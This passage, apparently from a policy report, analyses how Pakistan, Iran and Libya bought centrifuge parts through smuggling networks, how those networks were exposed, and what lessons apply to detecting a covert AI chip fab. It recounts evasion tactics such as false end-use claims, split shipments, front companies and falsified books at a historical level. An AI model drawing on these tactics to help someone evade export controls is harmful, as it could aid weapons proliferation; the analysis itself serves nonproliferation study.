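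Iran's engineers got round the problem by changing the design. The rotor assembly of their IR-2m combines carbon fibre with maraging steel, and that of the IR-4 is entirely carbon fibre. The Iran Primer estimates that either machine does four to five times the work of an IR-1. Iran had found a substitute for the part that Khan's suppliers never delivered to Libya in quantity. But although Iran had the P-2 drawings by 1996 at the latest, it did not begin installing IR-2ms at Natanz until around the start of 2013. Redesigning a centrifuge around a different material also took engineers that a customer like Libya did not have.

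Albright and colleagues report that Iranian industry has learned to make only the lower grades of carbon fibre, and that the raw fibre keeps for one to five years. Iran therefore could not buy a large stock while sellers were willing and rely on it later. Few companies make high-strength fibre, but many distributors resell it, and Iran's buyers concentrated on the distributors.

One group of traders bought centrifuge materials for Iran from about 2007 to 2013. Hamid Reza Hashemi, a dual American and Iranian citizen, managed a composites company in Tehran with Ali Reza Shokri, whom prosecutors later described as a member of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. They bought from a broker in New York state through a Turkish businessman and a European trader whom the indictments do not name. Their first shipment travelled through Europe and Dubai in 2008 and appears to have reached Iran. In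 2009 British authorities seized a second shipment, weighing 3,095 kilograms, before it could leave for Dubai.

American agents arrested Hashemi in December 2012 when he flew to New York to visit a supplier. By 2 January Shokri was discussing prices for another order, to go through Georgia. Albright and colleagues think that two consignments of carbon fibre probably reached Iran in 2013, but Bodetti (2019), in *An Iranian Plot to Acquire Carbon Fiber*, considers it unclear whether the fibre ever left the United States. Prosecutors said that Iran intended at least some of the group's fibre for centrifuge rotors and missile nose cones.

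Prosecutors also thought that the New York broker had not known the fibre was going to Iran. They may have been right, but the broker was not necessarily careful. Bodetti's search of public records suggests that the broker was an exporter arrested on the same day as Hashemi, for sending carbon fibre to China without the proper licence.

### Bearings and the 100,000 magnets

Little is publicly known about how Iran obtained the bearings at the bottom of its rotors, and the 10,000 preforms that Hibbs reported may have been for another country. A claim about the ring-shaped magnets at the top is much better known, but specialists disagree about what it shows.

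In February 2013 the Washington Post reported that Iran had tried to buy 100,000 ring magnets from China in 2011, citing purchase orders that nuclear researchers at Albright's institute had obtained (Warrick 2013, *Iran's Bid to Buy Banned Magnets Stokes Fears about Major Expansion*). *Ring Magnets* (Dalnoki-Veress and Lewis 2013) describes the evidence as an enquiry that an Iranian trading company, Jahan Tech Rooyan Pars, had posted on a Chinese website. The institute consulted an unnamed European government and an unnamed centrifuge expert, and concluded that the magnets generally matched those of the IR-1 and would require only minor changes to the bearing.

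Physics Today's *Iran attempted large-scale purchase of banned centrifuge magnets* (2013) noted that 100,000 magnets would be enough for 50,000 centrifuges, several times as many as Iran had. If the magnets were for centrifuges, Iran was planning a very large expansion, as the institute also concluded. But the institute withheld the magnets' dimensions because it considered them sensitive, so outsiders could not check how well the magnets suited centrifuges.

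Yousaf Butt, a physicist then at the Monterey Institute of International Studies, was the most persistent critic. In *What is the Quality of Scientific Evidence Against Iran?*, Butt (2014) called the story exaggerated and inaccurate. In LobeLog's *Q&A on the Iranian Nuclear Crisis with Yousaf Butt*, he said that there had been no purchase orders and that nobody had evidence of any actual magnets.

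Foreign Policy In Focus' *Latest Smoking Gun on Iran's Nuclear Program Just Another Misfire* gives his other objections. Loudspeakers, electric motors and medical scanners can also use these magnets. The magnets are ceramic, so they are brittle and almost impossible to machine, and a buyer who needed 100,000 of them for centrifuges would surely order exactly the right size. A secret programme would also be unlikely to post an open enquiry that began by describing the customer as "a great factory in south of Iran". The apparent supplier was a tiny firm in Chennai, India, whose owner said it sold magnets for loudspeakers, medical equipment and fridge decorations.

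Dalnoki-Veress and Lewis concluded that the magnets in the enquiry were strong enough for an IR-1 centrifuge, though they accepted that the buyer might have had another purpose. Some commentators had doubted that the magnets would work in a centrifuge at all, because the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls only considerably stronger ones. Dalnoki-Veress and Lewis found, however, that the magnets Pakistan had tried to buy in Germany in 1991 for the P-2 were no stronger than those in the enquiry. They also pointed out that Canada had sanctioned Jahan Tech Rooyan Pars in 2012 for supporting sensitive activities in Iran, without saying publicly what the company had done.

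Butt's point about openness is weaker than it looks, because a small trading firm might well look for prices on a public website before it had won a state contract. His point about the magnets' size is stronger. On the published evidence, an Iranian company asked about magnets that could have gone into centrifuges if Iran had altered the bearings. Nobody has shown who the final customer was or that a sale took place.

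### The MKS pressure gauges

Much more is known about how Iran bought pressure gauges, because American investigators recovered tens of thousands of messages between two of the traders. The gauges, called pressure transducers, convert pressure into an electrical signal. A centrifuge plant uses large numbers of them to monitor the near-vacuum in its machines and pipes. They must be very accurate and resist corrosion by uranium hexafluoride, and The Diplomat's *The Chinese Smuggler and the Iran Deal* (2016) says fewer than ten firms in the world make them.

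MKS Instruments, of Massachusetts, is the leading manufacturer of sensitive vacuum gauges. Chip fabs also use its gauges, because many of the tools that deposit and etch films work in a near-vacuum. King's College London's *Preventing the diversion of sensitive vacuum measuring equipment* (2014) describes MKS products as perhaps the best example of a dual-use "chokepoint technology", meaning an item without which some enrichment programmes could falter.

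MKS sold to Chinese customers through a subsidiary in Shanghai. From 2007 to 2012, several of the subsidiary's staff, led by the sales manager, Qiang Hu, secretly sold gauges to customers who had no licence to receive them. An outside middleman, Wang Ping, took delivery. According to Albright and colleagues, who drew on court papers, the group sometimes deceived headquarters by ordering extra gauges in the name of a genuine customer who already had an American export licence. At other times they named one of Wang's companies as the user and said it made medical cleaning equipment, and MKS applied for a licence in good faith. The group kept an accurate set of books for themselves and a false one for the auditors from Massachusetts.

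Iran's order reached this group through four other parties. In February 2009 Eyvaz, which was buying for Kalaye Electric, asked the Tehran trader Shahab Jamili for 790 gauges. Jamili turned to Sihai Cheng, a Shanghai businessman who had been supplying him since about 2005. Cheng told MKS Shanghai that his customer was in Singapore. The office asked for details and turned him away when he refused to give any. He then found Wang through a friend. Wang was also nervous and said he did not want the goods to go to the Middle East, but he agreed because the order was so large.

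MKS's ordinary checks had therefore worked at first. Cheng succeeded because he happened to find a middleman and a group of employees who were already selling gauges illegally. He assured Jamili that headquarters believed the gauges were for the "Chinese solar energy and semiconductor industry", so demand from China's chip fabs and solar plants served as cover for an enrichment programme.

The Iranian buyers told Jamili to divide the order so that it would attract less attention. Cheng sent 185 gauges in four shipments between April and August 2009, and another 1,000 in seven shipments in 2010 and early 2011. The gauges went from Massachusetts to Shanghai, then Hong Kong, then Tehran. Iran paid nearly $1,800 for each of the first gauges, while a legitimate customer would have paid $1,000–1,200 at the time. The premium was at least 50 per cent, twice the highest commission that Khan said his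 front companies had charged. Eyvaz complained about the price but kept ordering.

These gauges probably met a large part of Iran's needs. Albright and colleagues estimate that each cascade used about 20. At that rate, Iran needed 1,160 for the cascades it had installed by early 2012 and 1,780 a year later, not counting spares. The estimate is rough because it relies on photographs of one Iranian cascade and on Pakistani drawings. Albright was also an expert witness for the prosecution. But if Iran used fewer gauges in each cascade, Cheng's deliveries would have met an even larger share of its needs.

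How investigators first learned of the scheme is not public. One warning sign was an unusual rise in the number of gauges MKS was sending to Shanghai, but growth in legitimate sales would have produced the same rise. Iran itself provided another clue in 2008, when it published photographs of President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad touring the pilot plant at Natanz with MKS gauges visible on the equipment. The photographs showed that Iran was getting the gauges, but not who was supplying them.

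American agents arrested Hu in Massachusetts in May 2012. Stewart (2014), in *Enforcement action continues in relation to Iran's procurement of pressure transducers*, says the arrest purportedly resulted from a sting operation. The arrest came about five years after the illegal sales began and a year after Cheng's last shipment, and by then Iran had received all 1,185 gauges. British police arrested Cheng in February 2014, when he came to the country for a football match, and Britain extradited him to the United States. Hu received 34 months in prison and Cheng nine years.

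Stewart thinks Hu may not have realised that any of the gauges were going to Iran's nuclear programme, but Cheng knew. In 2009 he looked up Kalaye Electric and found a web page linking it to weapons of mass destruction. The judge in his case found that he had "knowingly provided material support to develop a nuclear weapon". According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Extradited Chinese National Sentenced to Nine Years for Providing U.S. Goods*, MKS was not a target of the investigation and cooperated with it. Jamili stayed in Iran, which refused to extradite him, and in January 2016 the United States dropped the charges against him as part of a prisoner exchange. Hu admitted that the group had sold thousands of gauges, and nobody has established where all of them went.

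This case is relevant to the second of the five conditions, that several firms sell each item or the buyer can make it. Iran had fewer than ten possible suppliers, yet it got more than a thousand gauges made by one of them, MKS, an American company that asked questions and applied for licences. Having few manufacturers makes an item easier to control only if they know where their goods go after leaving the factory. MKS later promoted direct factory shipment, which it called Controlled Delivery, to reduce the risk of diversion.

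Gauges would probably be among the easier purchases for a covert fab in China. Chipmaking is one of their main legitimate uses, so the buyer would hardly need to invent a false end use, but would still have to hide which fab the gauges were for. A gauge is also small enough to send by courier, so the case is weaker evidence of how anyone would divert a machine that fills a room.

### Copies and home production

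Gauges break often, so an enrichment plant needs a steady supply of new ones. As American prosecutions continued and manufacturers tightened their checks, Iran found it harder to get enough. Albright and colleagues think the shortage slowed its enrichment programme.

By then a Chinese company, Shanghai ZhengTai Instruments, had begun selling an alternative. An unnamed government gave a United Nations panel documents showing that a North Korean agent had bought the company's gauges in 2013 and 2016. The government said the company had copied MKS's designs and that more than a tenth of the gauges failed in testing, but North Korea evidently found them good enough for its centrifuges. China told the panel that the company had never exported anything, directly or through agents, although the company's website advertised foreign sales. Albright and colleagues suspect the company also supplied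 Iran but have no firm evidence.

Iran meanwhile set out to make its own pressure gauges. In April 2019 it opened a vacuum technology centre at Fordow, and one of the centre's purposes, according to an official film, was to create a domestic production line for the gauges. Albright and colleagues expect Iran will still have to import some of the more difficult components, at least one of which is probably export-controlled, so domestic production would reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers without ending it. The trade would also be harder to detect, because a seller is less likely to suspect a link to uranium enrichment when the order is for a small piece of metal foil than when it is for a finished gauge.

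Inferior copies might be less useful to a fab than to an enrichment plant. Operators can replace a gauge that fails on a cascade, but a gauge that gives false readings inside a deposition or etching tool can spoil every wafer that passes through before anyone notices.

### The Procurement Channel and the return of sanctions

In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its enrichment programme in return for relief from sanctions. The deal also created the Procurement Channel, a legal way for Iran to buy sensitive goods. Before a company could sell Iran an item on the control lists, its government had to apply to the United Nations Security Council, and a working group of the deal's members reviewed what the item was for and who would use it. The channel let inspectors and governments see what Iran was buying. It also made secret purchases easier to condemn, because buying a listed item outside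 the channel broke the rules whatever the item was for.

In July 2019, a year after leaving the nuclear deal, the United States sanctioned a network that it said was buying centrifuge materials for TESA. The network included an Iranian firm called Bakhtar Raad Sepahan, a Chinese aluminium company, and front companies in Belgium and China. Peel (2019) reports in *US Designates New Iran Centrifuge Material Supply Networks* that TESA allegedly bought some of the materials itself and obtained others through Iranian subcontractors, one of which used the Belgian front. Based on company registration data, Peel thought the transfers took place after the deal was adopted.

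Peel said this would be a serious violation of the deal if the allegations were true. The allegations are harder to assess than the charges against Cheng, because the American government can impose sanctions without proving its case in court. It was also trying to increase pressure on Iran at the time and had an interest in showing that Iran had cheated. The allegation is still plausible. Cheng's dealings with Jamili had included high-strength aluminium tubing, and Iran needed aluminium for the rotors of any new IR-1s. TESA may have avoided the Procurement Channel because an application would have revealed how much it was buying, and so how many centrifuges it planned to make.

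The channel lost much of its purpose after the United States withdrew from the deal in 2018, because companies that sold to Iran risked American sanctions even if the Security Council had approved the sale. It ended in September 2025, when Britain, France and Germany used a provision of the deal to restore the earlier United Nations sanctions. Those sanctions again prohibit governments from allowing the sale of centrifuge equipment and materials to Iran.

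Iran, Russia and China rejected the restoration as unlawful. China's position matters most for procurement, because the gauges came through Shanghai and the aluminium allegedly came from a Chinese company. Israel and the United States had bombed Natanz and Fordow in June 2025. To rebuild on the old scale, Iran would need to obtain many of the same goods again, without a licensed way to buy them abroad.

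## How the centrifuge networks were exposed

Dutch intelligence was watching Khan when he left the Netherlands in 1975, but nobody arrested him until 2004. For most of the years in between, at least one government knew part of what he was doing. The information that exposed his network, and others like it, came from wary sellers, informants, a seized cargo, a customer that gave up its weapons programme, exiles and inspectors. One source was seldom enough, because a government often needed information from one to make sense of another.

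### A steelmaker reports an order

In October 1986 Arshad Pervez, a Toronto businessman whose firm exported pillows, food and small televisions, asked Carpenter Technology, a Pennsylvania steelmaker, about maraging steel. He said his customer in Pakistan meant to remelt it, a strange use for such an expensive alloy. According to Judge Scirica (1989), in *United States of America v. Arshad Z. Pervez*, a Carpenter employee named Tomley notified the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and met customs officers, who told him to send Pervez a price. In November Tomley went to Toronto to discuss the sale and took along a customs agent posing as a Carpenter marketing analyst.

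Pervez gave several uses for the steel, including a space agency, a university project, rocket motors and anti-tank weapons. When he settled on turbines and compressors, Carpenter's staff told him that these would need far more metal than he was ordering, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Plot to Buy Steel for A-Arms Alleged* (1987). Over dinner in January 1987, Tomley said he thought the steel was for Pakistan's enrichment plant, and the agent later testified that Pervez nodded. The Commerce Department issued a fake export licence in March. In July, Pervez drove to Philadelphia to arrange the first shipment of the steel, which Carpenter had never made, and agents arrested him.

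The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *United States v. Arshad Pervez Exhibit List* includes a May 1985 letter in which the Commerce Department warned Carpenter about exports of maraging steel, 17 months before Pervez called. Tomley told Pervez that the department had directed the company not to make the steel for Pakistan. Declassified telegrams in the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) show that by September 1985 the State Department had also identified Multinational Inc., the Lahore firm Pervez was buying for, as a purchasing agent for Khan. Multinational's people had been trying to buy aluminium tubes in West Germany.

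So the government had already identified the buyer and alerted the seller, and Carpenter then told it about the order itself. *Future World of Illicit Nuclear Trade* (Albright, Stricker and Wood, 2013) recommends making this kind of exchange routine, because companies see the enquiries and governments may know who is behind them. Carpenter was unusually well placed to help because its steel had few buyers, so an order from an unknown trader stood out. No supplier to Khan's Libyan project is known to have made a similar report, and most of them made much less distinctive products.

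The sting achieved little beyond stopping the order. Brigadier Inam ul-Haq, who ran Multinational, left the United States just before agents could arrest him. A jury convicted Pervez on five of eight counts, but the appeals court threw out two of the convictions in 1989 after the law on entrapment changed. In 1990 he settled the case with a plea to one charge of attempting to export beryllium, another metal used in nuclear weapons, and went free on time served. The steel order was for about 25 tonnes, less than half what the middleman in Britain had reportedly supplied to Kahuta. A few weeks after Pervez's arrest, an American official told Pakistan's ruler, General Zia-ul-Haq, that the plant had already enriched uranium above 90 per cent.

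### Informants inside the Khan network

The CIA got much closer to Khan's later business of selling centrifuges. According to Arms Control Wonk (2008), George Tenet, then the agency's director, wrote in his memoirs that it gained access to the network from the late 1990s. Albright and Hinderstein write in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* that the network had been at least partly penetrated by 2000. The best-known informants were Urs Tinner, the consultant at the Malaysian factory; his brother Marco; and their father Friedrich, a vacuum engineer who had worked with Khan since the 1970s.

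Accounts of when the Tinners changed sides differ by about three years. The New York Times reported, according to Dawn's *Swiss family used to thwart N supplies, says NYT*, that the CIA recruited Urs in 2000 and that he later won over his father, Friedrich, and his brother, Marco. Friedrich told a Swiss court in 2012 that he alone had made the first contact. Albright and Rietz, who attended the trial, report in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case* that the family signed a $1 million contract, dated 18 June 2003, with a CIA front company. A Swiss parliamentary committee found, according to Swissinfo, that six CIA agents approached Marco on 21 June 2003 with what they said was a search warrant and persuaded him then to cooperate.

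If the earlier date is right, the CIA had an informant in the Malaysian factory before the factory shipped any parts, and the agency let several shipments go to Libya. If the later date is right, most of the parts had already left when the Tinners signed up, and the agency must have learned about the factory from somebody else. The contract is the strongest evidence, but it shows only when the arrangement became formal. The Tinners had reason to say little in court, since their work for a foreign intelligence service was itself an offence in Switzerland, although the government had blocked any prosecution for it.

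The judges thought the Tinners had cooperated mainly out of fear and for money, at a time when Tahir was slow to pay them. They traced 25.6 million Swiss francs in payments to the family, 22.5 million of it from Tahir. The CIA evidently did not have to pay them more than he did. A network of contractors who work for profit is vulnerable to this kind of recruitment, especially when it owes them money. People who buy for their own country may be harder to recruit. In early 1987 ul-Haq, who was also losing money, wrote to Pervez that "personal interests must not be allowed to overtake national interests".

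It is hard to establish how much the Tinners contributed. The New York Times reported that they had helped the CIA send sabotaged equipment to Libya and Iran, and Urs has said that he sabotaged some himself. But the family refused to give the court details, and the judges did not accept that their help had been significant. Much of the evidence is gone because the Swiss government secretly ordered the destruction of about 900,000 files from the case in 2007. Officials said they wanted to keep weapon designs from spreading, while Albright and Rietz attributed the decision largely to American pressure. Prosecutors rebuilt their case from copies that had not been destroyed.

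### The seizure at Taranto

By early 2003 the American and British governments had decided to shut the network down, according to Albright and Hinderstein. A former official told the Los Angeles Times (2005) how agents followed one consignment of centrifuge parts. They watched workers load five containers onto a ship in Kuala Lumpur, and a satellite tracked the ship to Dubai. There they watched Khan's associates move the containers to a German vessel, the BBC China. On 4 October, after the BBC China had passed through the Suez Canal on its way to Tripoli, the captain received a radio order to divert to Taranto in southern Italy. By one account in RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), officials there gave him the numbers of the containers they wanted, and American military trucks took them to a guarded warehouse.

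This was the last of the Malaysian factory's four shipments, and the other three had presumably reached Libya. The searchers at Taranto also missed centrifuge parts made in Turkey that were aboard the BBC China. Those parts went on to Libya, which later handed them over. The authorities had good information about five containers but apparently none about the rest of the cargo.

The seizure was more valuable as evidence than as a way to keep the parts from Libya. American and British officials could show Libya and Pakistan physical proof of the trade without revealing their informants. They kept the operation quiet at first, and Tenet later wrote that they had been reluctant to draw attention to it. Albright and Hinderstein think the news still came out too early, because some members of the network seem to have realised they had been discovered and to have destroyed evidence.

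### Libya opens its records

Libya announced on 19 December 2003 that it would give up its weapons programmes, after nine months of secret talks with American and British officials, according to Salama in *Was Libyan WMD Disarmament a Significant Success for Nonproliferation?* The talks had therefore begun about seven months before the seizure. Salama also points to Libya's long diplomatic and economic isolation as a reason for the decision. Tobey (2017), in *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case*, gives more weight to intelligence, which he says helped persuade the Libyans that they were unlikely to succeed. Both explanations could be right, since isolation could have led Libya to negotiate and the seizure could have made it harder to hold anything back.

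Investigators learned far more from Libya's disclosure than from the five containers. It led them to the Malaysian factory, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *NONPROLIFERATION* (2005) recounts, and to about half a dozen important workshops in all. Libya also gave inspectors a nuclear weapon design in two plastic bags from a Pakistani clothing shop, along with handwritten notes in English from lectures by Chinese weapons experts. The documents had no stated source, but the note-taker had added rude remarks about the head of Pakistan's atomic energy commission, Khan's rival.

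Tenet recalled that when the CIA told the Libyans that Khan had charged them $100 million, they replied that they had thought the price was $200 million. If his account is accurate, the agency was unsure of the size of the deal by a factor of two, even after years of inside access to the network. Libya's own account also had gaps, notably about its dealings with Khan in the 1980s.

Libya's records allowed the United States to put real pressure on Pakistan. Colin Powell, then secretary of state, said he had told President Pervez Musharraf in early 2004 that Washington would go public within weeks. Pakistan detained Khan shortly afterwards and then pardoned him. Albright and Rietz estimate that the network had more than 50 key people, and most never faced a court. A German engineer, Gotthard Lerch, was sentenced to five and a half years in prison and served two. Two of his associates in South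 Africa spent most of their sentences under house arrest. Malaysia held Tahir for four years without charge.

### Natanz and the inspectors

Iran's programme came to light through an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, which announced in August 2002 that the government was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz. Iran had by then been dealing with Khan's network for 15 years. International inspectors first saw its centrifuges in February 2003 and, according to Albright and Hinderstein, recognised a Dutch design that had been modified in distinctive ways. This pointed to Khan's Urenco blueprints, and so to Pakistan, which gave investigators a lead on the supplier without any purchase records.

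In September 2003 the IAEA's governing board asked all countries to help it resolve questions about Iran's purchases. Albright and Hinderstein describe "all countries" as diplomatic code for Pakistan. The resolution came just before the seizure at Taranto, so Pakistan would probably have had to answer for Khan even if the BBC China had reached Tripoli. The network was vulnerable to such inquiries because it had sold machines of the same family to several customers, which made each customer's machines evidence against it.

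Exposure did not stop Iran, however, because it had the designs, the engineers and no intention of giving up.

### How long it took

The table gives the approximate delays. "Disruption" means the arrest or seizure that broke up the trade in question.

| Trade | First known activity | First known official suspicion | Disruption | From activity to suspicion | From suspicion to disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
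| Pakistan's own purchases | 1975 | By 1975 | None that lasted | None | No end |
| Pervez's steel order | October 1986 | October or November 1986 | July 1987 | A few weeks | About 8 months |
| Khan's sales to Iran | 1987 | By the early 1990s | October 2003 | About 4 years | About 12 years |
| Khan's sales to Libya | 1989–91 | By 2000 | October 2003 | About 10 years | At least 3 years |
| Illegal sales of MKS gauges | 2007 | Not public | May 2012 | Unknown | Unknown (5 years in all) |

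Some of these dates make the authorities look more effective than they were. The Libya date is when American intelligence infiltrated Khan's network, but it may have learned that Libya was a customer later. Pervez's case looks like a quick success partly because it involved a single order. The firm behind the order had been under observation since at least 1985, and Pakistan kept buying after his arrest.

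The delays also have different causes. Western intelligence already suspected Khan for about twelve of the 16 years between his first sale to Iran and the seizure. A government prepared to act on those suspicions might have shortened the delay by twelve years, while better detection could have shortened it by about four. In Libya's case, most of the delay came before suspicion arose, so better detection could have saved more time than a greater willingness to act.

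### Why governments waited

In some countries, including Malaysia, prosecutors had no crime to charge. Even in the United States in 1987, a seller of raw maraging steel bars needed a licence only if it had reason to know that they were for uranium enrichment. A seller that asked no questions could therefore stay within the law, which is partly why Tomley's suspicion was so useful. In April 2004, after the Khan network was exposed, the United Nations Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have effective export controls and to make it a crime to help non-state groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

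Intelligence services also had reasons to keep watching rather than make arrests, because an arrest ends the flow of information and warns everyone not yet caught. The case for waiting is strongest for 2000 to 2003, when Libya was still far from enriching uranium and the delay helped expose most of the network at once. It is much weaker for the 1970s, when Pakistan built its enrichment plant while American officials watched Khan.

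The alliance with Pakistan was the largest obstacle. In 1979 President Jimmy Carter cut off aid over the plant at Kahuta, as the Symington amendment required. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, American aid to the Afghan resistance went through Pakistan, and in 1981 the Reagan administration got Congress to waive the law. In 1985 Congress passed the Solarz amendment, which required the government to cut off aid to any country that illegally tried to buy American goods for a nuclear weapon.

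Pervez's arrest was the obvious occasion to use the amendment. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that Kenneth Adelman, the head of the government's arms control agency, argued for cutting off aid, while the State Department worried that this would weaken Reagan's position in talks with Moscow on Afghanistan. In December 1987 the State Department's own intelligence bureau advised that the buying network "could not exist without the umbrella of government approval, protection, and funding". In January 1988 Reagan accepted that the amendment applied, but waived it on national security grounds. Some journalists have alleged that State Department officials warned Pakistan that arrests were coming. An American envoy did tell Zia that Washington had alerted his government to an urgent problem, but it is not public how specific those alerts were.

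American officials had the evidence in this case but gave priority to another concern. They faced a similar choice after 2001, when they wanted Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda. At other times they had less evidence. Pakistan routinely denied American accusations about Khan, and Albright and Hinderstein say the United States was unwilling or unable to produce enough proof to change Pakistan's position.

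Judgments of the intelligence services' performance depend on the period considered. Britain's official review of intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, extracts of which appeared in The Independent in 2004, called the uncovering of the network "a remarkable tribute". Albright and Hinderstein, who consider the whole period from the 1980s, find it disturbing that Khan bought and sold for more than two decades. The final operation was impressive, but by then Pakistan had nuclear weapons and Iran had the centrifuge designs.

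### The networks nobody found

All of this evidence comes from discovered networks. It cannot give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many others there were. Ten known networks would mean a rate of 100 per cent if no others existed, but 10 per cent if another 90 escaped notice.

The delays in the table have a similar problem. A network that trades for 15 years has many more chances to make a mistake than one that dissolves after a year of buying what it needs, so the discovered cases probably include too many long-lived networks. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Man Charged with Exporting U.S. Goods to Pakistan's Nuclear Program* notes that a network can take years to make a mistake suspicious enough to investigate. But the most careful networks may never make one, and they are missing from the table. These biases work in opposite directions and there is no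 way to tell which is larger, so an average of the known delays would mean very little.

These cases show that a network can supply a secret programme for more than a decade, even when intelligence services already suspect the programme. Libya's disclosure also allows a rare comparison between what a customer received and what governments had stopped. Governments had seized one of the Malaysian factory's four shipments and none of the Turkish parts on the same ship. They may have let some of the earlier shipments through on purpose, so one in four may understate their ability to stop them. But the CIA had informants inside this network, and governments would probably do worse against a network without any.

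Each new source also revealed dealings that had not been public before. Inspectors found the memoranda about Khan's offer to Iraq at the farm of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, but only after he defected. Evidence from Natanz led inspectors back to Pakistan, and Libya's records identified workshops that nobody had named in public. If two independent searches keep finding the same things, there is probably little left to find. Here the searches often found different things, which suggests that some dealings remain undiscovered, but the sources were not independent enough to support an estimate of how many.

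An undiscovered network is more likely to have been small, or to have resupplied a known programme, than to have equipped a complete enrichment plant that is still secret. Albright, Stricker and Wood count roughly two dozen countries that have pursued or obtained nuclear weapons in fifty years, almost all of them reliant on foreign supplies. The larger programmes have tended to become known eventually, through weapons tests, inspections, defectors or a change of policy. This record is weaker evidence that a covert fab would be discovered, because a country has to reveal its nuclear weapons for them to deter anyone, while the owner of a secret stock of AI chips could use them for years without telling anybody.

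## Buying equipment compared with being able to run it

Saying that a procurement network worked can mean that the goods arrived, that the customer's plant ran, or that the programme achieved what its government wanted. Most of the evidence is about deliveries, because invoices and seized containers show what a customer bought but little about what it did next. Khan's associates also had little need to track what happened after delivery, since their customers paid for equipment whether or not it ever enriched uranium.

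| Customer | Did the goods arrive? | Did a plant run? | Did the programme meet its aim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Yes, from 1975 | Yes, after several years | Yes |
| Iran | Mostly, from 1987 | Yes, after more than 15 years | Disputed, because the aim is disputed |
| Libya | Partly, from 1997 | No | Not if the aim was a weapon |

Pakistan succeeded by all three standards. Physics Today (2008) says Khan's copied designs and European contacts made possible the plant that produced the fuel for Pakistan's first bomb. But Pakistan needed nearly three years from its first purchases to enrich any uranium, and about ten to move on to the P-2 centrifuge.

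Iran took longer. It bought designs and sample machines in 1987, and parts for perhaps 500 centrifuges in the mid-1990s. Albright and Hinderstein think the size of the second order meant Iran had chosen a design and was ready to assemble a pilot plant. Yet in 2002 it was still building Natanz. By 2013 it had about 15,000 centrifuges and no known nuclear weapon. That would be a good result if the government wanted reactor fuel or the option of a weapon, but not if it wanted the weapon itself.

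### Why Libya never enriched uranium

A shortage of parts can't fully explain Libya's failure, though the missing P-2 rotors are the simplest explanation. Libya also had some uranium hexafluoride and 20 complete P-1 centrifuges, which began arriving in 1997. Twenty machines can't enrich much, but they would have given Libyan engineers some practice. Libya gave up the programme in 2003 without having enriched any uranium.

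Libya barely unpacked much of the equipment Khan sent, according to RUSI, and some accounts attribute this to the weakness of the Libyan state. In an archival history of the Iraqi and Libyan programmes, Braut-Hegghammer (2016) found that Libya's programme failed repeatedly over three decades. The failures began well before Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges, which suggests that the main problem was in Libya rather than with any one supplier.

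Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, quotes Khan as saying that the Libyans and Iranians "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how". Khan had an interest in making his sales look harmless, but Libya had given much the same reason when it turned down his first offer in 1984.

Montgomery, a political scientist, also mentions that Libya may have wanted the programme partly as a bargaining chip. If so, the purchases might have served a purpose even though no plant ever ran, because Libya needed only enough equipment to worry other governments. It did eventually trade the programme away in negotiations.

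Albright and Hinderstein took Libya's prospects more seriously. The network had promised continuing help with assembling and operating the plant. They thought Libya could have been making significant amounts of highly enriched uranium by the late 2000s if nobody had exposed the network. That would have required someone to agree to make the steel rotors, and the Libyans to do much better with thousands of centrifuges than they had with 20. It was possible, but Libya's earlier record makes it look unlikely.

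### What the drawings left out

Libya had full drawings of the P-1 centrifuge but could not make use of its machines because it lacked tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie's definition of this as knowledge that "cannot effectively be stored or transferred by entirely impersonal means".

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that if all nuclear weapons designers stopped work and trained no successors, a later generation would partly have to reinvent the bomb, even if it had the documents. A country that buys centrifuge drawings is in a similar position.

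Montgomery points out that Khan's drawings did not explain why Urenco's designers had chosen particular materials and tolerances. An engineer who doesn't know why a rotor is made of maraging steel can't easily judge whether another material would work. Iran's engineers eventually turned to carbon fibre, but the new machines were installed at Natanz at least 16 years after the P-2 drawings arrived.

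Drawings are also a poor way to teach someone to judge whether a part is good enough, so the Malaysian factory needed Urs Tinner as well as its machine tools. The lathe course in Spain may have taught Libyan technicians to make a part, but not to run a cascade, which they could learn only from someone who had run one or by running one themselves.

Montgomery (2005) argued in *Ringing in Proliferation* that buyers who lacked tacit knowledge depended on countries such as Pakistan that had already done the work. Governments could therefore best break up the networks by concentrating on those countries.

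A lack of tacit knowledge was not the only obstacle, though. Montgomery says the plans Khan stole were also incomplete and inaccurate, which are gaps in written knowledge that a thief with better access could have filled. Some of the equipment Khan sold was so poor that he had to send replacements, and even an experienced operator would have had trouble with it.

### Kemp's argument that states can manage alone

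R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and a former State Department adviser, doubts that a country needs a procurement network to get centrifuges. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argued that nearly any state could now make basic centrifuges without foreign help or any materials that export controls can restrict.

Kemp starts from the simplicity of the centrifuge, whose basic design dates from the 1960s and relies on straightforward mechanical engineering. In a chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense*, he writes that groups of 10 to 20 engineers have built prototypes in one or two years, and that some countries, notably the Soviet Union, later used such machines on a large scale to make nuclear weapons.

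Kemp's second premise is that governments have little left to control, because nearly all the design information is public and a basic centrifuge requires no exotic tools or materials. Controls on maraging steel may hinder a country that wants to build the P-2, but they do not stop one that would accept a simpler machine.

Kemp supports this with a historical count. Of the 20 countries that have acquired centrifuges, 17 began with small, simple ones, and 14 developed them without foreign assistance to a level suitable for making weapons. (The numbers vary slightly between accounts. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, gives 13 countries without outside help, and MIT News' *3 Questions* mentions 21 programmes.) Kemp also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran.

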